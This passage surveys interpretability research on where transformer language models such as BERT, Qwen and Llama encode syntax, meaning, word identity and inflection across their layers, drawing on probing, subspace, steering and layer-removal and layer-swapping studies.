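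Vector lengths vary much less in BERT, but Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even minor differences could affect the weights. The warning applies to the centre of gravity in Tenney and colleagues' study, and it should apply to GridLoc's layer weights too, because they also multiply vectors of different lengths.

Fayyaz and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate probe on each layer and measuring how much its predictions could shorten a message containing the labels. Sending 1,000 labels, each with 16 possible values, takes 4,000 bits if the receiver knows nothing about them. If a probe reduces this to 400 bits, including the bits needed for it to learn from the examples, the compression is 10. Higher compression means the labels are easier to extract from that layer.

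Tests on BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA (a model trained to spot words that another network has replaced) covered dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference and relations. In all three models, compression started fairly low, was higher in the middle layers and declined towards the top. This suggests that much of the information sits in the same broad range of layers within each model. Compared with BERT, that range was lower in XLNet and higher in ELECTRA.

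Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training tasks explain the difference. BERT and XLNet have to recover particular words in their top layers, while ELECTRA has to judge whether a word fits its context. If this explanation is right, where linguistic information sits depends on what the model needs for its output as well as on the kind of information.

### Word classes in Dutch and multilingual BERT

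A single kind of information can sit in several layers. De Vries and colleagues studied this in BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and in mBERT, a version trained on 104 languages. They tested for part of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference. Both models roughly followed the order known from English BERT, but mBERT's mixing weights always peaked in earlier layers than BERTje's. The weights formed fairly smooth curves across the layers, as one would expect if useful information appears and fades gradually.

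To study part of speech more closely, they trained a separate probe on each of the 13 sets of vectors in each model, including the look-up vectors. All 26 probes agreed on the correct label for 85% of the test words. Each of the other 1,720 words was mislabeled by at least one probe.

Among these harder words, accuracy on closed classes such as determiners and pronouns rose over about the first six layers and then stayed roughly level. Among the open classes, accuracy on nouns rose quickly, while accuracy on verbs kept rising for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers, and probes in the second half of the network confused nouns with adjectives much more often than those in the first half. De Vries and colleagues suggest that BERT's final layers represent the meaning of a particular word more than its grammatical class, because BERT has to predict the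 word itself.

For some words, the predicted label changed back and forth between layers. The Dutch word "maar" ("but") is a conjunction in one example, but BERTje's probes labeled it as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10. The probes correctly labeled "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective in the lowest and highest layers, but as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. These examples don't fit an account in which a single region of layers determines word class and passes a finished result to the next step.

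The individual words are also the examples most likely to vary by chance. De Vries and colleagues selected words with at least one error, and a borderline word's label can change between layers simply because each layer has its own probe. The trends for whole word classes are better evidence. They suggest that word class is widely available but that no single layer is best for every class, which is why de Vries and colleagues recommend combining layers.

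### Shared layers and separate directions

Two kinds of information can share a layer but stay separate if they use different dimensions of its vectors. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) searched the whole network for small groups of useful neurons, where a neuron is a single number in a layer's vector. BERT-base has 9,984 neurons by this definition, including those in the look-up vectors.

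They trained a linear probe on all the neurons and ranked them by their weights in the probe. In one experiment, they retrained the probe on increasingly large groups of top neurons until it was nearly as accurate as with all of them. In another, they set most of the neurons to zero without retraining the probe.

| Task in BERT | Neurons needed | Accuracy with the top 20% | Accuracy with a random 20% |
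|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 90.2 | 28.5 |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 84.3 | 64.3 |
| Short phrases | 1,000 (10%) | 89.0 | 75.8 |
| Detailed grammatical categories | 1,500 (15%) | 75.1 | 71.1 |

For detailed grammatical categories, which describe how each word combines with its neighbors, a random fifth of the neurons did almost as well as the best fifth. Durrani and colleagues take this to mean that BERT stores the information redundantly across the network. They also found that lower layers have more neurons specialized in word-level information, and higher layers more neurons specialized in syntax. The staged account also predicts this difference of emphasis. Of the four models they compared, they found that BERT was the most distributed, while XLNet had the most distinct sets of neurons and layers for different properties.

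Information doesn't have to line up with individual neurons, though. A linear probe's weights for each label define a direction in the vector space, and all the combinations of these directions form the task's subspace. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) compared the subspaces of nine tasks, from part of speech to sentiment and question answering. They measured the angles

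$$\theta_k = \arccos\big(\sigma_k(Q_A^\top Q_B)\big)$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ contain perpendicular directions that span the two subspaces, and $\sigma_k$ is the $k$th singular value of their product, a measure of overlap between 0 and 1. An angle of 0° means a shared direction, and 90° means no overlap. The floor and a wall of a room give one angle of each kind, because they share the line where they meet but are otherwise perpendicular.

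The experiment covered 290 versions of BERT-base, saved at different points in training runs from five random initializations. Subspaces for related tasks overlapped more. Part of speech and dependencies had very similar subspaces, and coreference was close to both, at least early in training. Entities overlapped more with part of speech and semantic tags than with dependencies. The overlaps were strongest between about 10,000 and 100,000 training steps and weakened as training continued to 2 million.

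Early in training, the centre of gravity for every task fell into the lower half of the network, then moved up. The tasks' centres of gravity spread apart over roughly the first 500,000 steps, with topic classification moving to lower layers and sentiment and inference to higher ones. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the traditional pipeline order emerges quite late in training.

The separation was never complete. At the end of training, the probes for part of speech, dependencies, semantic tags, entities and coreference still used a wide range of layers. Syntactic tasks and simpler semantic tasks both ended up near the middle on the centre-of-gravity measure, but spreading weight evenly across layers would give the same result. The overlap between subspaces should also be interpreted with some caution, because labels from different tasks often occur together. A determiner, for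 instance, usually has the same grammatical relation to its noun, so similar directions can help predict both its part of speech and that relation.

Work on individual units in newer models has found similar sharing within syntax. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) examined 67 syntactic phenomena in seven open models. Three kinds of English agreement, including subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, used overlapping units, but some other syntactic phenomena didn't. "Syntax" may therefore be too broad a category to have one location.

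### Separating syntax from meaning

If a model represents syntax and meaning in different directions, a probe for syntax should still work when a sentence makes no sense. Arps et al. (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, randomly swapped phrases between sentences while preserving their grammatical structure. Probes on four transformers still performed well on the resulting nonsense. This supports a separation between syntax and meaning, but it doesn't show that they sit in different layers.

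Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested both kinds of separation in DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of word classes but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

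For each layer, they then checked whether sentences that were close neighbors in one set had partners that were close neighbors in the other. A score of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the nearest neighbors match perfectly. Sentences with the same word-class sequence scored above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison kept the tokens in order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, with a clear drop only at the last layer. Syntactic and semantic information thus had different profiles across layers but overlapped through much of the network.

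The team also tried to remove each kind of information. To estimate a sentence's syntactic component, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same word-class sequence. For its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. They then removed the part of the sentence's vector $x$ that pointed in the direction of the average $c$:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot c}{|c|^2}\, c$$

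Removing the syntactic average cut a probe's accuracy at naming the word-class sequence from 85% to 10%, while removing the semantic average left it at 85%. The right paraphrase was among the three closest candidates 85% of the time before any removal, 66% after removing the semantic average and 90% after removing the syntactic one. In these tests, the two kinds of information were largely separable even where they shared layers.

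The neighbor comparison gave a less symmetrical result. Removing the semantic average hardly affected syntactic similarity, but removing the syntactic average noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax may also remove information relevant to meaning, such as a noun's position relative to a verb.

In this study, syntax is spread more evenly across layers than meaning, the reverse of what Tenney and colleagues found in BERT. The tests may explain some of the difference. Many words reveal their class without context, so sentences with the same sequence of word classes can have high similarity in the first layers without being parsed. The sentences also had at most ten words, which leaves little room for the long-distance links that kept some of BERT's semantic scores rising to the upper layers.

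## Does the order hold in newer language models?

BERT-large, the biggest model in Tenney and colleagues' study, has about 340 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. Many current decoders have billions. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to decoders with seven or eight billion parameters. *Echoes of BERT*, an October 2025 preprint of an earlier version of the paper, tests whether newer models repeat the order found in BERT.

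### Eight tasks in 25 models

The preprint covers eight linguistic tasks and reuses the metrics that Tenney and colleagues designed for BERT. It reports the same broad order in old and new models, including the recent decoder families Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. Syntax comes early, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and discourse late.

The right-hand column of the table gives approximate 2019 values for BERT-large, to show how far apart these groups were in the original study.

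| Position in the preprint | Tasks | Expected layer in BERT-large (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Part of speech, dependencies | 3.4, 5.7 |
| Middle | Entities, semantic roles | 4.6, 6.5 |
| Late | Relations, coreference | 9.4, 9.5 |

In BERT-large, the middle group comes on average only one layer after the early group, and entities come before dependencies. The late group comes almost four layers after the middle one. A three-group summary therefore combines a fairly clear difference with one that was hardly visible in BERT.

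The label "discourse" for the last group is also debatable. It is reasonable for coreference, which often links words in different clauses or sentences. But the relation task in the 2019 study involved deciding, for example, whether pressure caused a burst, which concerns meaning within one sentence. If relations count as semantic, the last group mixes two levels of the classical pipeline.

Even in BERT, studies disagree about where some of the lower steps happen. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of early work on the model, reports that some experiments found lower layers more useful for chunking (marking short phrases) and middle layers more useful for parsing. Others found the middle layers best for both chunking and part-of-speech tagging.

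Agreement between 25 models shows that the broad order isn't specific to BERT, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the order. If the coreference examples span more words than the dependency examples, they do so for every model, so context length could produce the same order in all 25. Ruling this out would require comparing the tasks at equal context length in the newer models, as Slobodkin and colleagues did in BERT-base.

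The objection from Niu and colleagues also applies to newer models. A task can have a high expected layer because its gains are spread evenly across layers, so "discourse comes late" may partly mean that coreference and relations keep improving over more layers.

The version published at the July 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics concentrates on word identity and inflection. Its abstract omits the eight tasks and the claim that newer models follow the pipeline order. It gives the range of models as BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the preprint's extends to Llama 3.1 8B. The two versions don't contradict each other, but anyone who cites the work for the full order is relying on the preprint.

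### Word identity and inflection

Word identity here means the dictionary word a form belongs to, and inflection means the grammatical features the form marks, such as tense. A probe for word identity should give the same output for "walked" and "walks" because they are forms of the same dictionary word, while a probe for tense should give the same output for "walked" and "jumped" because both are in the past tense.

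Li and Subramani tested both properties in six languages. Turkish is a demanding case because one stem can take several endings. For instance, "evlerimizden" means "from our houses" and consists of "ev" (house), "-ler" (plural), "-imiz" (our) and "-den" (from). A Turkish noun can have many forms, and a probe has to identify the same dictionary word in all of them.

A linear probe can read word identity well in early layers, but its score falls with depth, from about 0.95 to about 0.25 in Turkish. Scores for inflection stay between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer.

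These two ranges aren't directly comparable, because there are thousands of dictionary words but only a few values for a feature such as number or tense. Guessing among 1,000 equally common words would give a score of 0.001, so 0.25 would be far above chance, whereas guessing between two equally common values for number would already give 0.5. How the two scores change with depth is more informative than the difference between them at any one layer.

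The decline in word identity across layers fits the claim that processing has an order, since the identity of the current word is the most basic surface cue. BERT shows the same pattern for sentence length and word position, which become harder to read in deeper layers.

Word identity becomes harder for a linear probe to extract in a decoder's upper layers, perhaps because later layers add other information in overlapping directions. Given the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, the fall in probe accuracy doesn't mean that the upper layers lack the information.

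A probe can detect inflection, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, almost equally well at any layer. This doesn't fit the claim that each step has its own group of layers, which would place a low-level grammatical step like inflection near the bottom of the network.

A defender of the pipeline account could reply that the residual stream should keep a finished result available to later steps. The model might work out inflection in two layers and carry the result unchanged through the next thirty. A flat curve is therefore evidence against the idea that different layers store different kinds of information, but it can't show which layers computed that information.

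Probes may also reach correct answers differently at different depths. In an early layer, a probe can learn that "keys" is plural by recognizing the word, the kind of shortcut that Hewitt and Liang warned about. It could also recognize a token for a common ending. Word identity is much harder to read in the upper layers, so this shortcut should help less there. High scores in those layers are better evidence that the vectors represent number or tense in the same way across words.

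### How a label can be both early and everywhere

The claims that syntax comes early and that inflection is readable throughout can both be true because they rest on different measurements. The expected layer is based on how much a probe improves when it is given one more layer, while a probe on a single layer shows what is readable there.

Suppose a four-layer model gives these invented scores:

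| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, one layer only | 92 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Inflection, all layers so far | 92 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Word identity, one layer only | 95 | 90 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Word identity, all layers so far | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

For inflection, the gains are 4, 1, 0 and 0, so the expected layer is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0 + 4 \cdot 0}{5} = 1.2$$

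This puts inflection near the bottom of the model, although its score at the top layer is only two points below its best. For word identity, every gain is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the expected layer is undefined, even though its single-layer scores change more than those of any other property in the example.

An order based on expected layers can thus hold in a model where most low-level labels stay readable all the way up.

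### Readable but hard to steer

Li and Subramani also tried to change the information in the vectors. In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's internal state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, $v$ is the direction of the intended change, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. For example, subtracting the average vector of singular nouns from the average vector of plural nouns gives a direction for plural.

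Some of the models strongly compress their vectors in the middle layers, so the vectors vary along fewer dimensions. Li and Subramani found that steering was less effective in those layers, although probes remained accurate. Two layers with the same probe score can therefore differ in how easily an intervention changes the property. One possible reason is that steering along one direction in a compressed space disturbs several properties at once.

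During training, inflectional structure stabilizes early, while the representation of word identity keeps changing. This resembles what Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found in BERT, where the information for each task kept moving between layers long after probes could read it. Probing only the finished model misses these changes, and two models may hold the same information in different layers simply because they trained for different lengths of time.

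### Upper layers of next-word predictors

According to *A Primer in BERTology*, BERT's final layers are the most specific to its training task, and its middle layers transfer best to other tasks. If decoders' upper layers are also specific to their training task, they should differ from BERT's, because decoders are trained on a different task.

BERT's training procedure selects 15% of the tokens for prediction. It masks 80% of these, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT must predict the original token in all three cases. Nothing in the input marks which visible tokens were selected, so training puts some pressure on the model to keep the identity of every visible word available in its top layers.

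A decoder's top vector at "keys" is used to predict the next word, such as "to", so the identity of "keys" matters there only if it helps that prediction. Li and Subramani therefore suggest that transformers trade word identity for compact vectors suited to prediction. But they report the same pattern across all their models, including encoders, so next-word prediction can't be the whole explanation, although it might make the loss of word identity steeper in decoders.

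Information about inflection remains useful into later layers. When a decoder processes "The keys to the cabinet", it has to predict "are" from the vector at "cabinet". Attention at layer 20 can retrieve the number of "keys" only if the vector for "keys" still contains it at that layer. Preserving number through the middle and upper layers is therefore useful even at words where it doesn't affect the next prediction. This no longer applies at the top, because no later layer uses the vector.

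A decoder also handles corrections differently. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT can use "playoffs" to recognize "toronto" as a team. At every layer, a decoder's vector for "toronto" can use only "he smoked" as context. If the decoder needs "playoffs" to recognize the team, the correction can appear only in the vectors of "playoffs" or later words. Edge probing uses only the vectors inside the labeled span, so it would miss that correction.

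A decoder's lack of access to later words affects some tasks more than others. In "Maria left the keys in Toronto because she was in a hurry", the vector for "she" can already reflect "Maria", which is the information a coreference probe needs. But "left" could begin a verb phrase, as it does here, or describe a noun, as in "the keys left on the table", and the words that settle its role may come after it. Low-level labels can therefore be harder to read in a decoder because those later words are unavailable at every layer.

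### Comparing layers across models

"Early" and "late" also need a common scale, because newer models differ widely in depth. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of psycholinguistic features in ten encoders and decoders, lists these dimensions for five of its models:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 40 | 5,120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 24 | 2,880 |
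| Mistral-24B | 24 billion | 40 | 5,120 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 62 | 5,376 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 | 5,120 |

GPT-OSS-20B has as many layers as BERT-large, and Qwen3-32B has almost three times as many. Coreference has an expected layer of about 9.5 in BERT-large, or 40% of the way up. The same relative depth in Qwen3-32B would be layer 25 or 26. If coreference instead took a fixed number of layers, it would become readable only 15% of the way up Qwen3-32B.

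*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) supports comparing models' layers by relative depth. The study finds the nearest neighbors of each text's vector at every layer of two models. If the models have $n_1$ and $n_2$ layers, comparing these neighbors for every pair of layers, one from each model, gives an $n_1 \times n_2$ table of similarities. Because the method compares lists of neighbors, the two models' vectors can differ in length and in how they use their dimensions.

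In one example, layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B shares many nearest neighbors with layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B. The models have 32 and 42 layers, so these layers are 94% and 95% of the way up. Different companies trained the models independently. The similarities appeared only at corresponding depths, and other layers of Llama gave quite different neighbors.

This suggests that different models go through a similar progression and stretch it to fit their depth, as Tenney and colleagues observed in the two sizes of BERT. Such stretching is better evidence for gradual change than for a series of steps that each take a fixed number of layers. The study doesn't identify the linguistic content of the progression, though, because two texts can be neighbors due to their topic, wording or grammar, and the lists of neighbors don't show which.

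### Function words and content words

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) connects the geometry of the layers more directly to language by comparing function words, such as "the" and "of", with content words, such as "cabinet", in BERT, GPT-2 and models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. It describes certain tokens as magnets and calculates their strength and polarity from the geometry of a layer's vectors.

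In early layers, the repelling magnets are overwhelmingly function words. This tendency weakens with depth, and the polarities change in the middle of the network. The paper links the early pattern to syntax and the later one to semantics, and proposes this division as a new way to map the classical pipeline onto layers.

The method doesn't train a probe, so it avoids the problem of probes that memorize labels. But a model can separate most function words from content words without analyzing the sentence, because function words are few and extremely frequent, and it can recognize most of them from the word string alone. The early pattern could therefore reflect word frequency rather than parsing.

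The later part of the argument is weaker still, since the paper says only that the magnet structure "hints at semantics emerging late". A decline in the contrast between two word classes doesn't show what takes its place. The results do show that newer decoders and BERT share a change across layers, and that this change doesn't depend on the choice of probe.

Li and Subramani's preprint tests the full set of linguistic tasks only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Models of different depths behaved similarly, so somewhat larger ones plausibly do too, but this does not establish the order in the largest current systems.

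## What happens when layers are removed or swapped?

Researchers can remove a layer instead of probing it, or swap two layers, and measure how much the output changes. In a strict pipeline, each step needs the output of earlier steps, as a parser needs word classes, so removing one step should ruin everything after it, and swapping two should do nearly as much harm. If the work on each kind of information extends over many layers, as in the staged account, losing one layer should make the output only slightly worse.

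In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed and swapped layers in models that predict the next word. They found that changing the middle layers did little damage, and proposed that processing goes through four stages.

### Removing a layer or swapping two neighbors

The revised version of June 2025 covers 16 decoders with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters: four GPT-2, four Pythia, three Microsoft Phi, three Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3.2 models. The detailed comparison of removals and swaps uses the GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have 12 to 48 layers. The text is one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection.

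Lad and colleagues remove a layer by setting what it adds to the residual stream to zero, a method called zero ablation. The next layer then receives the removed layer's input unchanged. They swap two adjacent layers by running the later one first, so the order 1-2-3-4-5 becomes 1-2-4-3-5. They don't train the model afterward, so its layers can't adapt to the change.

One of their measures is how often the model's top-ranked next word stays the same. Another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original probabilities $P$ and the new probabilities $Q$, added up over every word $w$ in the vocabulary:

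$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \ln \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.7, "were" 0.2 and "is" 0.1, and that removing a layer changes these values to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The divergence is

$$0.7 \ln \frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.039$$

The top word is still "are", so the other measure does not change, even though the ungrammatical "is" has become twice as likely.

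The models kept between 72% and 95% of their original top predictions. These figures measure agreement with the unaltered model, so a wrong prediction that stays the same counts as preserved. Swapping middle layers did less harm than removing them. Scores on three benchmarks (commonsense completions, easy science questions and predicting the last word of a passage) showed a similar trend.

The 72% to 95% range evidently leaves out the first layer, because removing or swapping that layer was catastrophic in every model. The models spread their probability over many words instead of concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

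Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the look-up table because it converts word vectors into the form that the other layers use. They also describe it as a function of the current token alone, which can't be literally true because its attention already brings in earlier tokens. But their main point is plausible: without the first layer, the rest of the network receives vectors unlike any it received in training.

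*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier reported an even milder effect. In that test, only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between.

Newer models don't always fit this pattern. In the preprint *No Free Swap*, independent researcher Garcia (2026) removed single layers from three decoders and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. Layer numbers start at 0.

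| Model | Layer removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | 5 | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 11 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 17 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73.9% |

The middle layers are again the safest to remove. But removing layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, which is neither the first layer nor the last, raises perplexity by almost 75%. Something in that layer is hard to replace, which would be unexpected if the process were purely gradual. The test doesn't show whether this has anything to do with linguistic structure.

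Removing several layers together also does more damage than the combined effect of removing each one alone. In GPT-2 Medium, removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raises perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. These increases compound to 18.0%, but removing all three layers together raises perplexity by 22.3%. Garcia attributes the difference to each removal changing the input to the layers above. Removing five carefully chosen middle layers from Qwen3-8B still raised perplexity by 45%, so layers that can each be removed with little damage can't necessarily all be removed together.

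### Why residual connections allow this

In a network whose layers replace their input, the output of two layers is $f_2(f_1(x_0))$, and removing the first one leaves the second with input of the wrong kind. A transformer layer adds to its input instead. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ stand for what two successive layers add, then

$$x_1 = x_0 + f_1(x_0)$$

$$x_2 = x_1 + f_2(x_1) = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\big)$$

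The last term mixes two things, namely what layer 2 would add without any help and what it adds because layer 1 came before it. One can separate them by defining the interaction

$$c_{12} = f_2\big(x_0 + f_1(x_0)\big) - f_2(x_0)$$

so that

$$x_2 = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_0) + c_{12}$$

The first three terms are direct paths. They carry the original vector and what each layer computes from it alone. Only $c_{12}$ is an indirect path, which runs through both layers in order. Removing layer 1 and swapping the layers give

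$$x_{\text{removed}} = x_0 + f_2(x_0)$$

$$x_{\text{swapped}} = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_0) + c_{21}$$

where $c_{21}$ is the interaction in the reverse order. A removal loses both layer 1's own contribution and the interaction. A swap keeps both direct contributions and merely exchanges one interaction for the other. This explains why a swap can do less harm than a removal, provided that the interactions are small or similar in both orders.

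Replacing the vectors with single numbers makes the possibilities easier to compare. The starting value here is 10:

| What the two layers do | Normal order | Layer 1 removed | Layers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 adds 2, layer 2 adds 3 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Layer 1 adds 2, layer 2 adds 3 only if layer 1 has already run | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Each layer doubles its input | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The middle row is a small pipeline, and both removing and swapping layers damage its output. In the top row, no layer depends on another, so swapping layers does no harm and removing one loses only what that layer would have added.

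The order also makes no difference in the bottom row, yet the layers depend on each other, since 10 of the final 40 come from their interaction. The doubling example shows that interactions don't have to be small for a swap to be harmless, only equal in both orders. This contradicts Garcia's argument that if two layers can be swapped without harm, their interaction must be small and each must work nearly independently of the other. Harmless swaps are therefore weaker evidence against dependence than they seem.

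A path can go through or around each layer, so each added layer doubles the number of paths. A 24-layer model has $2^{24}$ paths, or about 16.8 million, and removing one layer leaves half of them. Lad and colleagues think training takes advantage of these paths by producing many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel and contribute to the same prediction. They also consider self-repair, in which later layers correct errors from earlier ones. Their removals and swaps don't distinguish between the two explanations.

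Another possible explanation is that current training methods don't make proper use of the parameters in the deeper layers. Andrey Gromov and colleagues raised this possibility, among others, in a 2024 study of removing whole blocks of layers. If so, a model may tolerate the loss of a deep layer because that layer never learned to do much, and the result would reveal little about how a transformer organizes the work it does perform.

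### Iterative inference and larger rearrangements

The idea that residual layers refine a shared estimate comes from work on ResNets, image-recognition networks that also add each layer's output to a running total. As *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* recounts, Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that ResNets tolerate the deletion of layers, while similar networks without residual connections don't. The first layer was exceptionally important in ResNets, too.

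Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer of a transformer moves a token's vector slightly closer to a good prediction. Lad and colleagues contrast this with the view that particular components have distinct jobs, such as repeating a sequence from earlier in the text. The purest form of iterative inference would rule out different stages, because every layer would make much the same small correction.

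Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tested how alike the middle layers are. They worked mainly with BERT-large and Llama 2, a decoder whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They kept the first and last few layers in place and changed a block in the middle, which they gradually widened. The block ran in one of these ways:

- skipped altogether
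- replaced by copies of the model's central layer
- in reverse order
- in random order, averaged over ten attempts
- in parallel, with every layer receiving the same input and the model averaging their outputs
- in parallel, with the average going through the same layers again, three times in all

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central layer did by far the most damage, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. Skipping the middle layers was much less harmful. The middle layers therefore don't all perform the same operation, even though each can work with vectors from several layers away. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers share a format but have different functions.

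Garcia's measurements suggest that layers are more similar to each other in some models than in others. In GPT-2 Medium, most pairs of layers between 3 and 12 could replace each other with a divergence below 0.10. In Qwen3-8B, no pair of neighboring layers met that threshold, although swapping neighbors was much less disruptive than copying one over the other. The gap between the effects of copying and swapping grew during the training of two Pythia models.

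In the Painters study, changing the order of the layers caused a gradual decline in performance, and both reversed and random order did better than skipping the layers. Random order also did better than reversed order, which indicates that order matters, since a random order keeps half of all layer pairs in their original order on average and a full reversal keeps none. The original order is therefore useful but not indispensable.

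Running the layers in parallel removes every indirect path within the block. It also worked better than skipping the layers, though not better than reversing them, and repeating the parallel step three times clearly improved the results. Repetition lets layers use what others added in earlier passes, so the improvement suggests that at least some layers benefit from one another's results.

The effect depended on the task. Under most of the changes, scores fell furthest on math word problems and science questions. Commonsense completion and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which noun is being referred to, were less sensitive to layer order. This fits poorly with a strict pipeline, since coreference comes last in the classical order and should depend on every earlier step. But word associations can settle some of these questions, so a model might still answer them after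 losing its analysis of the sentence.

The BERT results are weaker evidence than the Llama 2 results because the standard tests for BERT include further training on each task, during which the model can adapt to its rearranged layers.

Lad and colleagues looked for iterative refinement in individual components of Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They swapped layers and compared each moved layer's addition to the residual stream with its addition in its original position and with that of the layer it replaced. In the earlier half of the network, the output of an MLP that moved down was more like that of the MLP it replaced than like its own original output. From around the midpoint, MLPs produced much the same output after being moved, in directions almost unrelated to their neighbors' output. Refinement of a shared estimate may therefore describe the earlier half of these models better than the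 later half.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues divided processing into four stages because removing or swapping layers did more damage at both ends of the model than in the middle. They also compared the vectors of all layers and found blocks of neighboring layers with similar vectors. The table lists the stages from the bottom of the model to the top.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main measurement |
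|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining tokens into words and names | Attention to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | Building up features of meaning from context | Probe accuracy |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning those features into candidate next words | Logit lens, prediction neurons |
| Residual sharpening | Removing poor candidates | Suppression neurons, size of the MLP output |

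These stages describe progress towards predicting a word, not the steps of the classical pipeline. Parsing, semantic roles and coreference would all fall mostly under feature engineering, so the four stages could exist without any fixed order among these linguistic steps.

The evidence for detokenization comes from attention. A tokenizer may split a rare word such as "refurbishments" into several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can use the word's meaning. Early layers attend disproportionately to nearby tokens, as measured by the total attention to the previous five tokens, and attention becomes less local with depth.

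Lad and colleagues also compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens form one word with sequences whose last four don't. In Pythia 2.8B, they found an attention head in layer 2 that links the final token of such a word to its earlier tokens, most strongly to the first. This is more specific evidence than the general preference for neighboring tokens, which would also help a model recognize short phrases.

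One test of the feature engineering stage used a linear probe trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, such as "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. Even the best scores are below 65%, and guessing would give about 50%, so the probe finds only a modest amount of information about word meaning at the peak. One reason may be that a decoder can't use later words, so in a phrase such as "the bank of the river" it processes "bank" before it reaches the clue.

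The logit lens, which Aoyama and Schneider applied to BERT, shows how close each layer is to a prediction. With the model's output matrix $W_U$, and leaving out the normalization step, softmax turns the scores after layer $\ell$ into the probabilities

$$P^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, x^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is:

$$H^{(\ell)} = -\sum_w P^{(\ell)}(w) \log_2 P^{(\ell)}(w)$$

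A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between 50,000 has about 15.6 bits. Entropy stays high through the early and middle layers, so the features the probe finds there haven't yet led to a confident prediction. From around the midpoint, entropy and the divergence from the final output both fall steadily. Lad and colleagues treat this turning point as the start of prediction ensembling.

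As with BERT, the output step may be unable to use the information in a middle layer, so the model may have made progress towards the next word even when entropy is high.

Prediction neurons appear at about the same depth, which independently supports the turning point. Each MLP neuron has an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every word in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron leaves most scores nearly unchanged but strongly raises a few, such as those of words ending in "-ing". A suppression neuron instead strongly lowers a few scores.

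Prediction neurons become more common through the later layers, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the top. The classification uses only the model's weights, so it doesn't depend on a trained probe or a choice of sentences, but it also can't show how often a neuron is active or how much the output depends on it.

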